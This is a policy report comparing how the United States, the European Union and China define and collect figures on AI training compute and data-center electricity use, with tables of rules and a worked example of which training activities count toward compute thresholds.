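# Common Definitions for Reporting AI Compute and Energy Use in the United States, the European Union and China

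## What common reporting would measure, and for whom

Artificial intelligence runs on specialised chips, which companies house by the thousand in data centers and which use a lot of electricity. Governments have begun to collect figures on the calculations those chips perform and the power they draw. The United States, the European Union and China each do this under their own rules, so their figures often cannot be compared. Under common reporting, the three would agree on what to count and how to count it.

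Regulators need figures on AI compute and energy use to decide which AI models to inspect, grid engineers need them to decide where to build power lines, and governments may want them to judge how far a rival's AI program has advanced. Much of the confusion about "AI compute" comes from using a figure suited to one of these purposes for another.

### The units

Engineers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. No chip holds its top speed for a week, because it spends time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. The share of its top speed that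 a chip achieves is its utilization. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, suggests assuming 30% utilization for large language models, which cuts the A100's weekly total to about 5.7 × 10^19 FLOP.

Speed also depends on numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. FP16 uses 16 bits and FP8 uses 8. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. The chipmaker NVIDIA lists its H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for FP16 and 3,958 trillion for FP8. Both figures assume sparsity, a technique for skipping zeros, and are halved without it (NVIDIA, 2024). At the lower speeds, reaching one EFLOPS (10^18 FLOP/s) takes about a thousand H100s at FP16 or five hundred at FP8. Reporting the headline FP8 speed for a machine that runs FP16 without sparsity would overstate its speed fourfold.

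Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference uses the finished model to answer questions or do work. By Epoch AI's rules of thumb, inference takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per token for each of the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output. A token is a word or part of a word. Training takes about six, since working out how to adjust the parameters takes twice as many operations as producing the output. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP for a thousand-token answer and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on ten trillion tokens. Thirty billion such answers, or thirty for each of a billion users, would take as many operations as the training run.

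Electricity is also measured as both a rate, in megawatts (MW), and an amount, in megawatt-hours (MWh). The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) explains in *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?* that one megawatt for one hour makes one megawatt-hour. The International Energy Agency (IEA) says the demand of very large AI data centers can exceed 100 MW. A site drawing 100 MW continuously for a year would use 876,000 MWh.

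Some of that power goes to cooling and other equipment instead of computers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead. IEEE's *Power Usage Effectiveness* defines it as the whole facility's energy divided by the energy of the computing equipment, so a site that draws 130 MWh while its computers use 100 MWh has a PUE of 1.3. The industry average depends on how sites are weighted. *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), a survey by the data-center advisory firm Uptime Institute, reports an average PUE of 1.52 if every site counts equally and 1.36 if bigger sites count for more.

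### Why governments count compute, and why they count energy

A safety regulator would like to know what a model can do, especially whether it can do anything dangerous. Testing for that takes time and can't start until the model exists. An estimate of training compute is available earlier, because developers need one to budget for a training run. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud company could confirm the total without seeing the model's design or data. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold exempts small firms. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million.

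Compute is linked to capability through scaling laws, the observed pattern that more training compute lowers a model's prediction error. Models with lower error tend to have better skills, which tend to bring more risk. All of these links are loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, takes a similar view in its *Issue Brief*, which treats compute as a useful stand-in until there are better ways to measure capability directly.

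There is now decent evidence on how crude a proxy compute is for capability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gathered scores for about 7,000 versions of openly available models on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, it estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of compute used in pre-training, the largest stage of training. It fitted these curves to older models and checked them against newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the curve held to within two percentage points. On mathematics, newer models kept exceeding it, so the same compute yielded better scores than before. The compute curve's calibration error was 2.2%, compared with 3.6% for a flat line that ignored compute, which is a real but modest improvement.

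The relationship between compute and capability also changes over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates, from two families of models, that the compute needed for a given capability falls four- to fivefold a year, with error bars from no change to tenfold. If the central estimate is right, a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP last year needs 2 to 2.5 × 10^24 this year, and a model with that capability falls below a threshold that it would have crossed a year earlier.

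Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, because developers can also increase capability at inference by letting a model reason for longer or sample many answers. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers once might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute at inference. Training compute also does not measure a company's total effort, as Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* indicates.

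These findings conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues measured openly available models on standard tests, while Ansari writes about what developers can add after training. Both are compatible with Heim and Koessler's recommendation to use compute as a first filter for choosing which models to inspect more closely, but neither supports using compute to decide how dangerous a particular model is.

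Electricity use matters for grids, bills and the climate, not as a measure of a model's capability. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centers of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a million MWh) and projects 950 in 2030, about 3% of world demand. It projects their emissions at around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's total. New demand can raise bills where supply is tight, because it forces new investment, and lower them where there is spare supply, because it makes better use of existing plants.

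Electricity use would be a poor substitute for compute. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, while newer uses such as reasoning and video take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text.

### Three uses, three figures

| Use | Figure needed | When | Error that would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying safety rules | Total FLOP for one model | Before or during training | A small one, but only near the threshold |
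| Planning power supply | Peak MW at one site | Years ahead | Anything large enough to change what gets built |
| Confidence between rivals | FLOP/s a country holds, and its largest training runs | Continuously | A missing site or a hidden run |

For safety rules, growth in training compute matters more than most measurement error. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a 30% error in the count equals about two months of growth, so it barely changes when the rules start to apply to the leading developers. The error matters more for a company near the threshold. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes "systemic risk", includes Aramco's Metabrain at 1.1 × 10^25, an estimate that Epoch AI labels low-precision. An error of 10% would be enough to change whether the rules apply.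 The Frontier Model Forum suggests allowing approximations that change the total by less than 5%, which is precise enough for most models but would still leave a few cases open to dispute. The bigger problem is that, as Epoch AI expects, regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models above any fixed threshold or keep raising it.

Grid planners need to know a data center's peak power demand. A FLOP total is no use for this, and last year's megawatt-hours are not much better. A data center that runs steadily at 50 MW uses 438,000 MWh a year, and so does one that runs at 100 MW half the time and shuts down for the rest, but the second needs wires and power stations that can supply twice the power. This is why the US federal electricity regulator defines a "large load" by its peak, at more than 50 MW, according to the law firm White & Case's summary of its orders.

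Peak load is hard to report because it lies in the future and the customer is guessing or bargaining. ERCOT (2026), the Texas grid operator, forecast 367,790 MW of demand by 2032, against an all-time record of 85,508 MW. In its monthly bulletin, ERCOT (2026) said the forecast is probably too high. RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty*, from an energy nonprofit, reports that large customers due to connect in Texas between 2022 and 2024 came on about 220 days late on average, and that data centers reached only about half the load they had requested. Better metering would not have fixed this, but common definitions of "requested load" and "load actually reached" might, since planners could compare the two and discount the next round of requests.

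Rival governments need different measurements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four set numerical limits, and the thresholds above which they ban training runs outright differ by up to a factor of 1,000, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two of the four also cap computing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s.

The speed cap exists because a cluster of chips stays in a building, while a training run ends within weeks or months and leaves little evidence. The cap also limits how much computation anyone can do in secret. At 30% utilization, a cluster at the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s needs about four days to reach 10^25 FLOP but more than a year to reach 10^27. That speed is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at FP16 but only 50,000 at FP8, so a treaty that didn't specify the precision would leave the limit ambiguous by a factor of two. Between rivals, though,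 a declaration that is 10% off for every site would do less harm than one that is exact but omits a site.

### Agreeing to define, to report and to be checked

Agreeing on AI compute involves three steps, though diplomats and journalists often talk about it as one. A government can take any of these steps without committing to the next.

The PUE standard is an example of a definition without a reporting requirement. ISO/IEC (2026), the joint work of two international standards organizations, specifies in about 35 pages where to put the meters and how to present the result. It also states that the series sets no limits or targets. Using it is voluntary, so a company can accept the whole definition without publishing its PUE.

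Reporting adds a duty, or at least a request, to file the number. In a voluntary pilot, EIA (2026) has asked 196 companies that run data centers in three US regions about their energy use. In a letter that Senator Warren's office (2026) published the same day, senators urged the agency to make annual reporting mandatory, arguing that accurate grid planning depends on it.

Verification means that someone other than the declarer checks the figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which reviews existing compute rules including the EU's and the since-revoked US order on AI, concludes that all of them rely on self-reported figures and that none has an independent technical way to confirm a declared total. Reporting alone would not ensure verification. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI at the inference stage and judged that fifteen already have the necessary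 technology in commercial use, but that none is adequate against a capable state running the models itself.

An inspector cannot call a declaration false unless both sides have agreed on what it should contain, so a vague definition can protect a cheat better than concealment. Definitions do not depend on inspections, however, so work on them is worthwhile even for a government that doubts it will ever get inspections.

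### Identical rules, recognised rules and converted figures

The United States, the European Union and China could produce comparable figures without adopting identical laws. Identical laws would be the most thorough option, with one definition and one form that a company would fill in once. They would also be the hardest to achieve, since three legal systems would have to change together, and keep doing so as the technology changed.

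Under mutual recognition, each government keeps its own rule and accepts reports made under another's, as countries do with driving licences. This spares paperwork for companies such as developers that sell in both Europe and America, but it does not make the numbers comparable, because governments accept the reports without having to compare them. The US government would learn very little from it about Chinese computing capacity.

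A conversion formula lets each government keep its own rules and converts the reported figures. Suppose one government collects data on the electricity that computers use and another on the electricity that the whole site uses. PUE converts between the two, exactly if each site reports its own PUE but only approximately with an industry average. For example, 1,000 MWh at the computers becomes 1,520 MWh at the site's meter using one of the Uptime Institute's averages and 1,360 MWh using the other.

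Definitions of compute also differ in what they count. The EU's text includes fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, while Heim and Koessler would leave it out. In 2024 they estimated that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest ordinary case that they knew of, so a fixed percentage correction would usually be enough to convert between the two counts. But they also found a small robotics model for which the figure was 200%.

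Converting a year's megawatt-hours to a peak in megawatts requires a record of the load over time, and converting a cluster's FLOP/s to a run's FLOP requires the hours and the utilization. It would therefore help if a common form included the number and type of chips, the precision, the hours and the meter readings as well as the total. Each government could then work out the figure its own rule needs.

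## What the three jurisdictions collect today

Of the three jurisdictions, only the European Union requires AI developers to record both the computation and the electricity used to develop a model. In the United States, two states use training compute to decide which developers their safety laws cover, and the federal government is preparing a survey of data centers' electricity use. China's government publishes a national total of computing speed and sets efficiency limits for data centers. All three have asked at least some data centers for their annual energy use and PUE, but neither figure shows how much of a site's work is AI.

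### The EU's rules for AI models

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its compute rules apply to general-purpose models, which are models that can do many different tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. Since developers book their chips in advance, most will know before training starts that they will cross it.

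A developer can argue that its model is safe enough despite the compute used to train it, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that the Commission had de-prioritized the criteria for designating models, so the FLOP count is the main criterion for now. The Act provides for a public list of systemic-risk models, but the list need not include their compute.

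Developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation, whether their models are above or below the threshold. Annex XI of the Act requires it to include the training compute, the training time and the model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. Developers must give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on request. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

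If the developer doesn't know the energy use, Annex XI allows an estimate based on the computing resources used. This is practical, but the estimate is just chip time multiplied by an assumed power draw, so an inspector can't use it to check the compute figure.

Some developers may not have to give an energy figure. Most large developers follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how to comply with the Act, and its documentation form lets them omit the figure if a cloud or hardware supplier has not provided information critical to the estimate. A Member of the European Parliament complained that this contradicts the Act. The Commission replied that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate, and the complaint went to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates EU institutions. She opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to address the energy point and explain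 why it could not assess individual parts of the Code, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. She requested a first meeting by 20 March 2026.

The complainant's argument seems stronger. A developer that rents its chips may not have electricity meter readings, but it knows how many chips it rented and for how long, because it paid for them. The Annex accepts estimates based on computing resources, so nearly all developers should be able to produce one.

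The estimates would still be hard to compare because there is no official method for making them. The Act empowers the Commission to write one, but Bertuzzi also found this on the de-prioritized list in February 2026. That spring, the Commission opened a consultation on much the same subject. Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU* describes an anonymous questionnaire for companies that develop or deploy AI and for their suppliers. It covered energy use in training and inference, how easily companies can get the data, and which measures of AI performance would suit an efficiency figure.

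These two moves are compatible because the consultation is for an outside study commissioned by the Commission, and the study is not binding. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the results would inform a measurement framework and perhaps an energy and emissions label for AI, and that the AI Office will publish only an aggregated summary of the replies. According to MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system*, the Commission lacks a legal basis for the label in the AI Act. Until a method exists, two developers with identical training runs can record different energy figures and both comply. Annex XI also does not specify whether the energy "of the model" includes the electricity used to run it after release.

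The EU's penalties are much larger than any in the United States or China. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect or misleading information. It has had this power since August 2026, though developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance. In the Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments mainly to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, and left the 10^25 threshold and Annex XI unchanged.

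### The EU's rules for data centers

A different law, the Energy Efficiency Directive, covers electricity reporting by site. Operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment must report each site's total energy use, the energy use of its computing equipment, water use, reused heat and renewable energy to a European database every year. The PUE is the total energy use divided by the energy use of the computing equipment. Data centers that exclusively serve defence or civil protection are exempt.

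The EU directive covers data centers of all kinds, so the operators of a bank's server hall and an AI training site fill in the same form. The directive does not separate AI from other work. Operators report server capacity as a benchmark score, not in FLOP/s, so no one can calculate Europe's total AI computing speed from their reports.

The public sees only totals for each country and for the EU as a whole. The rules keep individual sites' figures confidential, but the Commission and national governments hold them. The EU could therefore recalculate its totals with a different size threshold for an exchange with other governments, without asking any company for new data.

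Each member state sets its own penalties, and the reports may soon matter more. Uptime Institute's *China* (2025), a briefing that compares Chinese rules with European ones, describes a proposed update to the directive that would set maximum PUE values. Data centers that open from 2027 would need a design PUE of 1.3 and an operating PUE of 1.4 within three years, and older ones would have to reach 1.5 by 2030. German law already sets PUE limits. A limit of 1.5 gives an operator at 1.52 a reason to reconsider where it places its meters, because their placement affects the reported PUE.

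### The United States: compute decides who is covered

The United States came close to collecting better compute data than any government does now. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a computing cluster in a single data center would also have had to report the cluster's location and total computing power if it was theoretically capable of 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough connections between its machines.

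That second part is close to what rival governments would want to know about each other. But the order did not specify a numerical precision, and a company could have stayed under the reporting threshold by splitting a cluster between two sites. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

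State law still uses the 10^26 figure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release such a model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

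New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments in 2026 changed its original criteria and brought it close to California's law, with the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

Neither law requires a developer to state how much compute it used. A regulator can infer from a company's filings only that one of its models exceeded 10^26 operations, and would have to investigate to learn more. The laws also depend on developers to decide for themselves whether they are covered, so if a company miscounts and files nothing, there is no false figure for anyone to find. The EU's notification requirement has the same weakness at 10^25 operations, but the developer's documentation should at least contain the compute figure.

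The difference in thresholds is easier to deal with. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP requires notification in the EU but falls below the thresholds in both state laws, so an American regulator may have no record of a model that the EU classes as a systemic risk. An information exchange could solve this by passing on the notifications.

A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the framework works as a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether developers report compute or energy figures under it.

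### The United States: a survey of electricity use

Electricity reporting is moving faster. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026) criticizes the EIA's voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC for covering only a fraction of the country's data centers and letting each company report on just one of its sites. A company that can choose its site will presumably choose a favorable one, so the pilots are a poor basis for a national estimate.

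EIA's first data center surveys were mainly a test of the questions. EIA (2026) told Senator Warren in April that it would use the answers to improve the questionnaire, then run a second round in at least three more states by the end of September and develop a mandatory national survey. The questions covered annual electricity use, power generated on site, the type, age and floor area of the building, PUE and "server metrics". Each site received only some of the questions, to save respondents time.

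Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) summarises the notice that the EIA published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 27 November. The national survey, Form EIA-872, would go every year to data centers designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. The EIA expects 1,400 responses, which would take 12,200 hours and cost respondents $1,158,268 in total. The first survey would run in 2027 and cover the previous year. The public can comment on the proposal until 26 January 2027.

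Each response takes about 8.7 hours and costs about $830, a trivial amount for a site that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build. The short time also suggests that the form is short. A few hours is enough to copy annual totals from bills and meters, but probably not to assemble the record of load over time that a grid planner would need to work out a peak.

The proposal defines a site fairly precisely. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the definition covers separate buildings or clearly marked-off areas that house servers, storage and network equipment, along with their backup power and cooling. Campuses where several buildings share power and cooling would also have to report. Because the threshold is based on design capacity, a half-empty site would still have to file.

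It is unclear whether companies will have to answer the EIA's survey or which questions it will include. The EIA told senators in April that it planned a mandatory survey, but Voltgrid News found nothing in the November notice about whether filing would be compulsory. The agency appears to have the power to require answers. A letter from senators, which Senator Warren's office published in March, cites a 1974 law that lets the agency demand data from facilities that consume a lot of energy. The notice does not include the survey questions. If the final form drops the server metrics from the pilots, it will contain no questions about computing.

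The EIA would publish only aggregates, under a federal law that keeps survey responses confidential, so local communities would learn little about nearby data centers. Contracts between data centers and utilities are often confidential too, as the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren notes.

A new law should create a second federal source of data. On 3 December President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) describes as mainly a reform of permits for energy projects. According to 商傳媒, the act also requires the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, the annual return that electric utilities file. The EIA could then compare figures from the companies that sell the electricity with figures from those that use it.

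The comparison will only work if both forms cover the same sites. EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026) reports that the new law's grid-cost rules apply to AI data centers, software-service facilities and cryptocurrency mines. If the revised Form 861 covers the same facilities but EIA-872 leaves out the mines, the two totals will differ even if everyone reports honestly. The utility's figure would also leave out power that a data center generates on site.

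Grid operators are collecting their own data on the largest users. In July, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) reported that PJM, which runs the grid across 13 eastern and midwestern states, planned to register large users and potentially cut their power during shortages. Federal regulators have since approved a proposal for utilities to report users of 50 MW or more to a large-load registry, according to 商傳媒. The registries come closest to what grid planners need because they are based on peak load, but a 30 MW training cluster would fall below the 50 MW threshold.

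None of this limits how much electricity a data center uses or requires it to use electricity efficiently. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* found no binding energy standards that apply specifically to the operation of private data centers.

### China: a national total and limits on efficiency

China regulates the efficiency of data centers closely, and it is the only one of the three jurisdictions that regularly announces its total AI computing speed. According to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), a vice minister at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) said the country had 1,882 EFLOPS of "intelligent" computing capacity, meaning capacity suited to AI, at the end of March 2026.

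The newspaper does not report the numerical precision of the 1,882 EFLOPS figure, which greatly affects how much hardware it represents. At FP16, the total is equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s. At FP32, which uses 32 bits per number, an H100 performs only 67 trillion FLOP/s, so the same total would take 28 million of them. That many is hard to believe because China cannot legally buy the H100, so the ministry is probably counting at a lower precision than FP32.

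The National Data Administration, which coordinates data policy, also published a figure for intelligent capacity, 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024. Capacity would have had to grow 21-fold in fifteen months to reach 1,882 EFLOPS. But an H100 is about fifteen times faster at FP16 than at FP32, so if the two agencies count at different precisions, that could account for most of the increase. Neither total comes with a breakdown by site or company that would confirm or rule this out.

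Individual data centers report mostly on efficiency. Chinese standards with the prefix GB are mandatory, and those with GB/T are recommended. GB 40879-2021 grades data centers by energy efficiency, and the Uptime Institute says current policy requires Level 2 or better, which implies a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3 or less. A similar standard for servers, GB 43630-2023, excludes high-performance systems, which probably include most machines that train AI models.

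GB/T 44989-2024, in force since June 2025, is China's first national standard for evaluating "green" data centers. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says the China Electronics Standardization Institute led the drafting under MIIT's oversight. The standard covers resource use, design, procurement, operations and services, and gives more weight than before to how efficiently a site uses its computing equipment. It is formally a recommendation, but under current policy facilities are expected to reach Level 2 "in principle".

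In important regions, operators need to meet PUE targets to get a site approved and licensed. The 2025 targets were below 1.3 for new large data centers, 1.25 or lower for those in the national computing hubs, and below 1.5 for existing ones. Five central agencies carry out the policy and provinces administer the targets. New projects that plan to meet the targets get cheaper electricity. The Uptime Institute warns of fines for operators that fall short, and regional authorities have promised that offenders will be "severely dealt with".

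SESEC gives an average PUE of around 1.4 for Chinese data centers in 2023. Because licences are at stake, operators have a reason to understate their PUE, so this average warrants more suspicion than one from an anonymous survey. Even an accurate PUE does not show how much energy a site uses, since a site with a PUE of 1.25 could use ten thousand megawatt-hours a year or a million.

China's Energy Conservation Law covers large energy users in every industry. Organizations that use energy equivalent to at least 10,000 tonnes of coal a year must report their total energy use to the authorities annually. For a data center running entirely on grid electricity, that threshold is about 81,000 MWh a year, or a constant load of about 9 MW. An organization that files a false report and fails to correct it faces a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan, which is too small to give large energy users much incentive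 to report accurately.

The EU has site-level reports from data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment, the US survey would start at 1 MW, and the Chinese law covers sites of about 9 MW or more in total. These thresholds suggest that a common cutoff of 10 MW for the whole site would be a workable starting point for comparing electricity use. None of the three would have to collect data on additional sites, and the cutoff would still include every very large AI data center.

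China's rules for AI models produce little information about compute. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if their service could influence public opinion. The 2023 measures that set this requirement contain no FLOP threshold and no duty to report energy use. According to compliance guides, the application form has a field for the computing resources used to train and run the model, so the regulator probably learns something about a developer's hardware, but it does not get a standard count of operations. Companies do not need to file models they use only internally, and the regulator publishes little beyond the names of registered services.

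### The rules side by side

| Rule | Quantity | Unit | Threshold | Recipient | Published? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act notification | Training compute of one model | FLOP | 10^25 | European Commission | Names of models only | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU: AI Act, Annex XI | Training compute and energy of one model | FLOP; no official method for energy | None, but most open-source models are exempt | AI Office, on request | No | Same |
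| EU: Energy Efficiency Directive | Annual energy, PUE, water and heat at one site | kWh for energy | 500 kW of computing equipment | European database | Totals by country | Set by each member state |
| California: SB 53 | None; compute decides who is covered | FLOP | 10^26; more duties above $500 million revenue | Office of Emergency Services, for incidents | Developers' own safety documents | $1 million per violation |
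| New York: RAISE Act (from January 2027) | None; compute decides who is covered | FLOP | 10^26 and $500 million revenue | State regulator, for incidents | Developers' own safety documents | $1 million, then $3 million |
| US: Form EIA-872 (proposed) | Annual energy and site characteristics | Not yet announced | 1 MW of computing equipment | EIA | National totals | Not stated |
| China: MIIT capacity figure | National AI computing speed | EFLOPS, precision not stated | None | MIIT | National total | None |
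| China: GB 40879 and PUE targets | Efficiency of one site | PUE | Varies by region and age of site | Provincial authorities | National average | Loss of approval; fines |
| China: Energy Conservation Law | Annual energy of one organization | Tonnes of coal equivalent | 10,000 | Energy conservation authorities | No site-level figures | 50,000 yuan |
| China: generative AI filing | Description of hardware; no FLOP or energy | None | Public services that could influence opinion | Cyberspace Administration | Names of services | Suspension of the service |

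## Defining training compute so that everyone gets the same number

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP, like the one in the California and New York laws, is ambiguous until drafters specify which activities count, how to count them and how much error is acceptable. Otherwise, two companies could train identical models and honestly report totals that differ by a factor of two.

### An invented training run

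Suppose a developer pre-trains a language model with 400 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, this takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer also uses compute in five other ways:

- Reinforcement learning (1.0 × 10^25 FLOP). After pre-training, the model attempts problems, and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely.
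- Synthetic data (1.2 × 10^25). Another model writes text for the new model to train on, and the developer keeps this text private.
- Discarded branches (0.8 × 10^25). The developer trains trial versions and abandons them.
- A teacher model (5.0 × 10^25). The developer trains a separate model and then trains the new one to imitate it. Engineers call this distillation.
- Recomputation (1.5 × 10^25). During pre-training, the chips delete intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later.

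Together, the six items come to 1.67 × 10^26 FLOP.

### Which activities count

This developer would get different answers from three published sets of rules. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) covers all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, apart from a list of exclusions that may change with the technology. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* gives the industry's principles. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) expect companies to move compute into whatever a rule leaves out, so in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* they want developers to count everything they spend on a project.

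| Activity | 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private synthetic data | 1.2 | Yes | No rule | Yes |
| Discarded branches | 0.8 | No | No | Yes |
| Teacher model | 5.0 | No | No rule | Yes |
| Recomputation | 1.5 | No | No | Yes |
| Total | 16.7 | 9.4 | 8.2 to 14.4 | 16.7 |

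Training compute is 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's rules, just below the 10^26 threshold in the two state laws, and 1.67 × 10^26 under the broadest rules, well above it. Under the Forum's principles, a developer could report a total above or below the threshold, depending on whether it counts the compute for synthetic data and the teacher model. The Forum treats models as separate unless the developer has trained them together, which suggests leaving the teacher out.

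*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a narrower test than the Commission's. An activity counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. In the invented run, only pre-training and reinforcement learning count, for a total of 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The study would exclude synthetic data generation because a developer can store the data and use it for other models, though it acknowledges that the AI Act's preamble lists this activity among those to count.

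Even a narrow test has to cover more than the training updates. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system, learned by playing against itself. Choosing each practice move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on that move took about 10^11, so a rule that counted only the training step would miss over 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues count both, because the practice positions were of little use to any other model. Similarly, in reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes many attempts and then learns from them. The Commission's general rule seems to cover the attempts, but a common definition should include them explicitly.

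The European Commission counts the compute used to generate all synthetic data, including rejected samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count all 100. If the invented developer kept one sample in ten, counting only the text it kept would cut its reported compute for synthetic data from 1.2 × 10^25 to 0.12 × 10^25. But the Commission also exempts failed experiments in generating synthetic data, and it does not define how these differ from rejected samples. A developer that threw away a whole batch could call it a failed experiment and leave it out.

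The Commission also exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, since it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. The invented developer could therefore publish its synthetic data and subtract 1.2 × 10^25 from its total. Casper and colleagues also exempt free, open resources, but suggest that regulators still count any that the same developer released shortly before development began, for example in the preceding six months.

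The teacher model's compute is the largest disputed item, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distillation among the ways to get around a threshold. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. They say that V3 gained a lot from distillation from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, and that the figure left out what R1 cost to train. However, DeepSeek made R1 by further training a base version of V3, so adding the two totals would count the same pre-training twice. Still, the $6 million covered only part of the work behind V3, and it is easy to mistake for the cost of the whole project.

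A rule that counts a teacher model's compute toward its students' totals must also cover teachers that train several models. If a teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, counting it in full for each of five students would add 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP to the developer's totals. Dividing that compute among the students would let a developer shrink every total by training more of them. Casper and colleagues do not propose a rule for this. Counting the teacher in full seems better for thresholds, which apply to one model at a time, but anyone adding up a national total would then have to remove the duplicates.

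The Commission, the Forum and Erben and colleagues exclude discarded branches on the grounds that abandoned work is not part of the final model. Casper and colleagues reply that developers often train several versions and pick the best, so the rejected ones helped to produce the model. They have a point about selection, but general research is much harder to assign to one model, and they accept that some ambiguity is inevitable. The choice also matters more than the figure of 0.8 × 10^25 suggests. Final training runs take up a minority of developers' research compute, so a strict count of everything could more than double some totals.

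Recomputation saves memory but adds nothing to the model's capability, so a count meant to track capability should leave it out. The repeated operations still use electricity.

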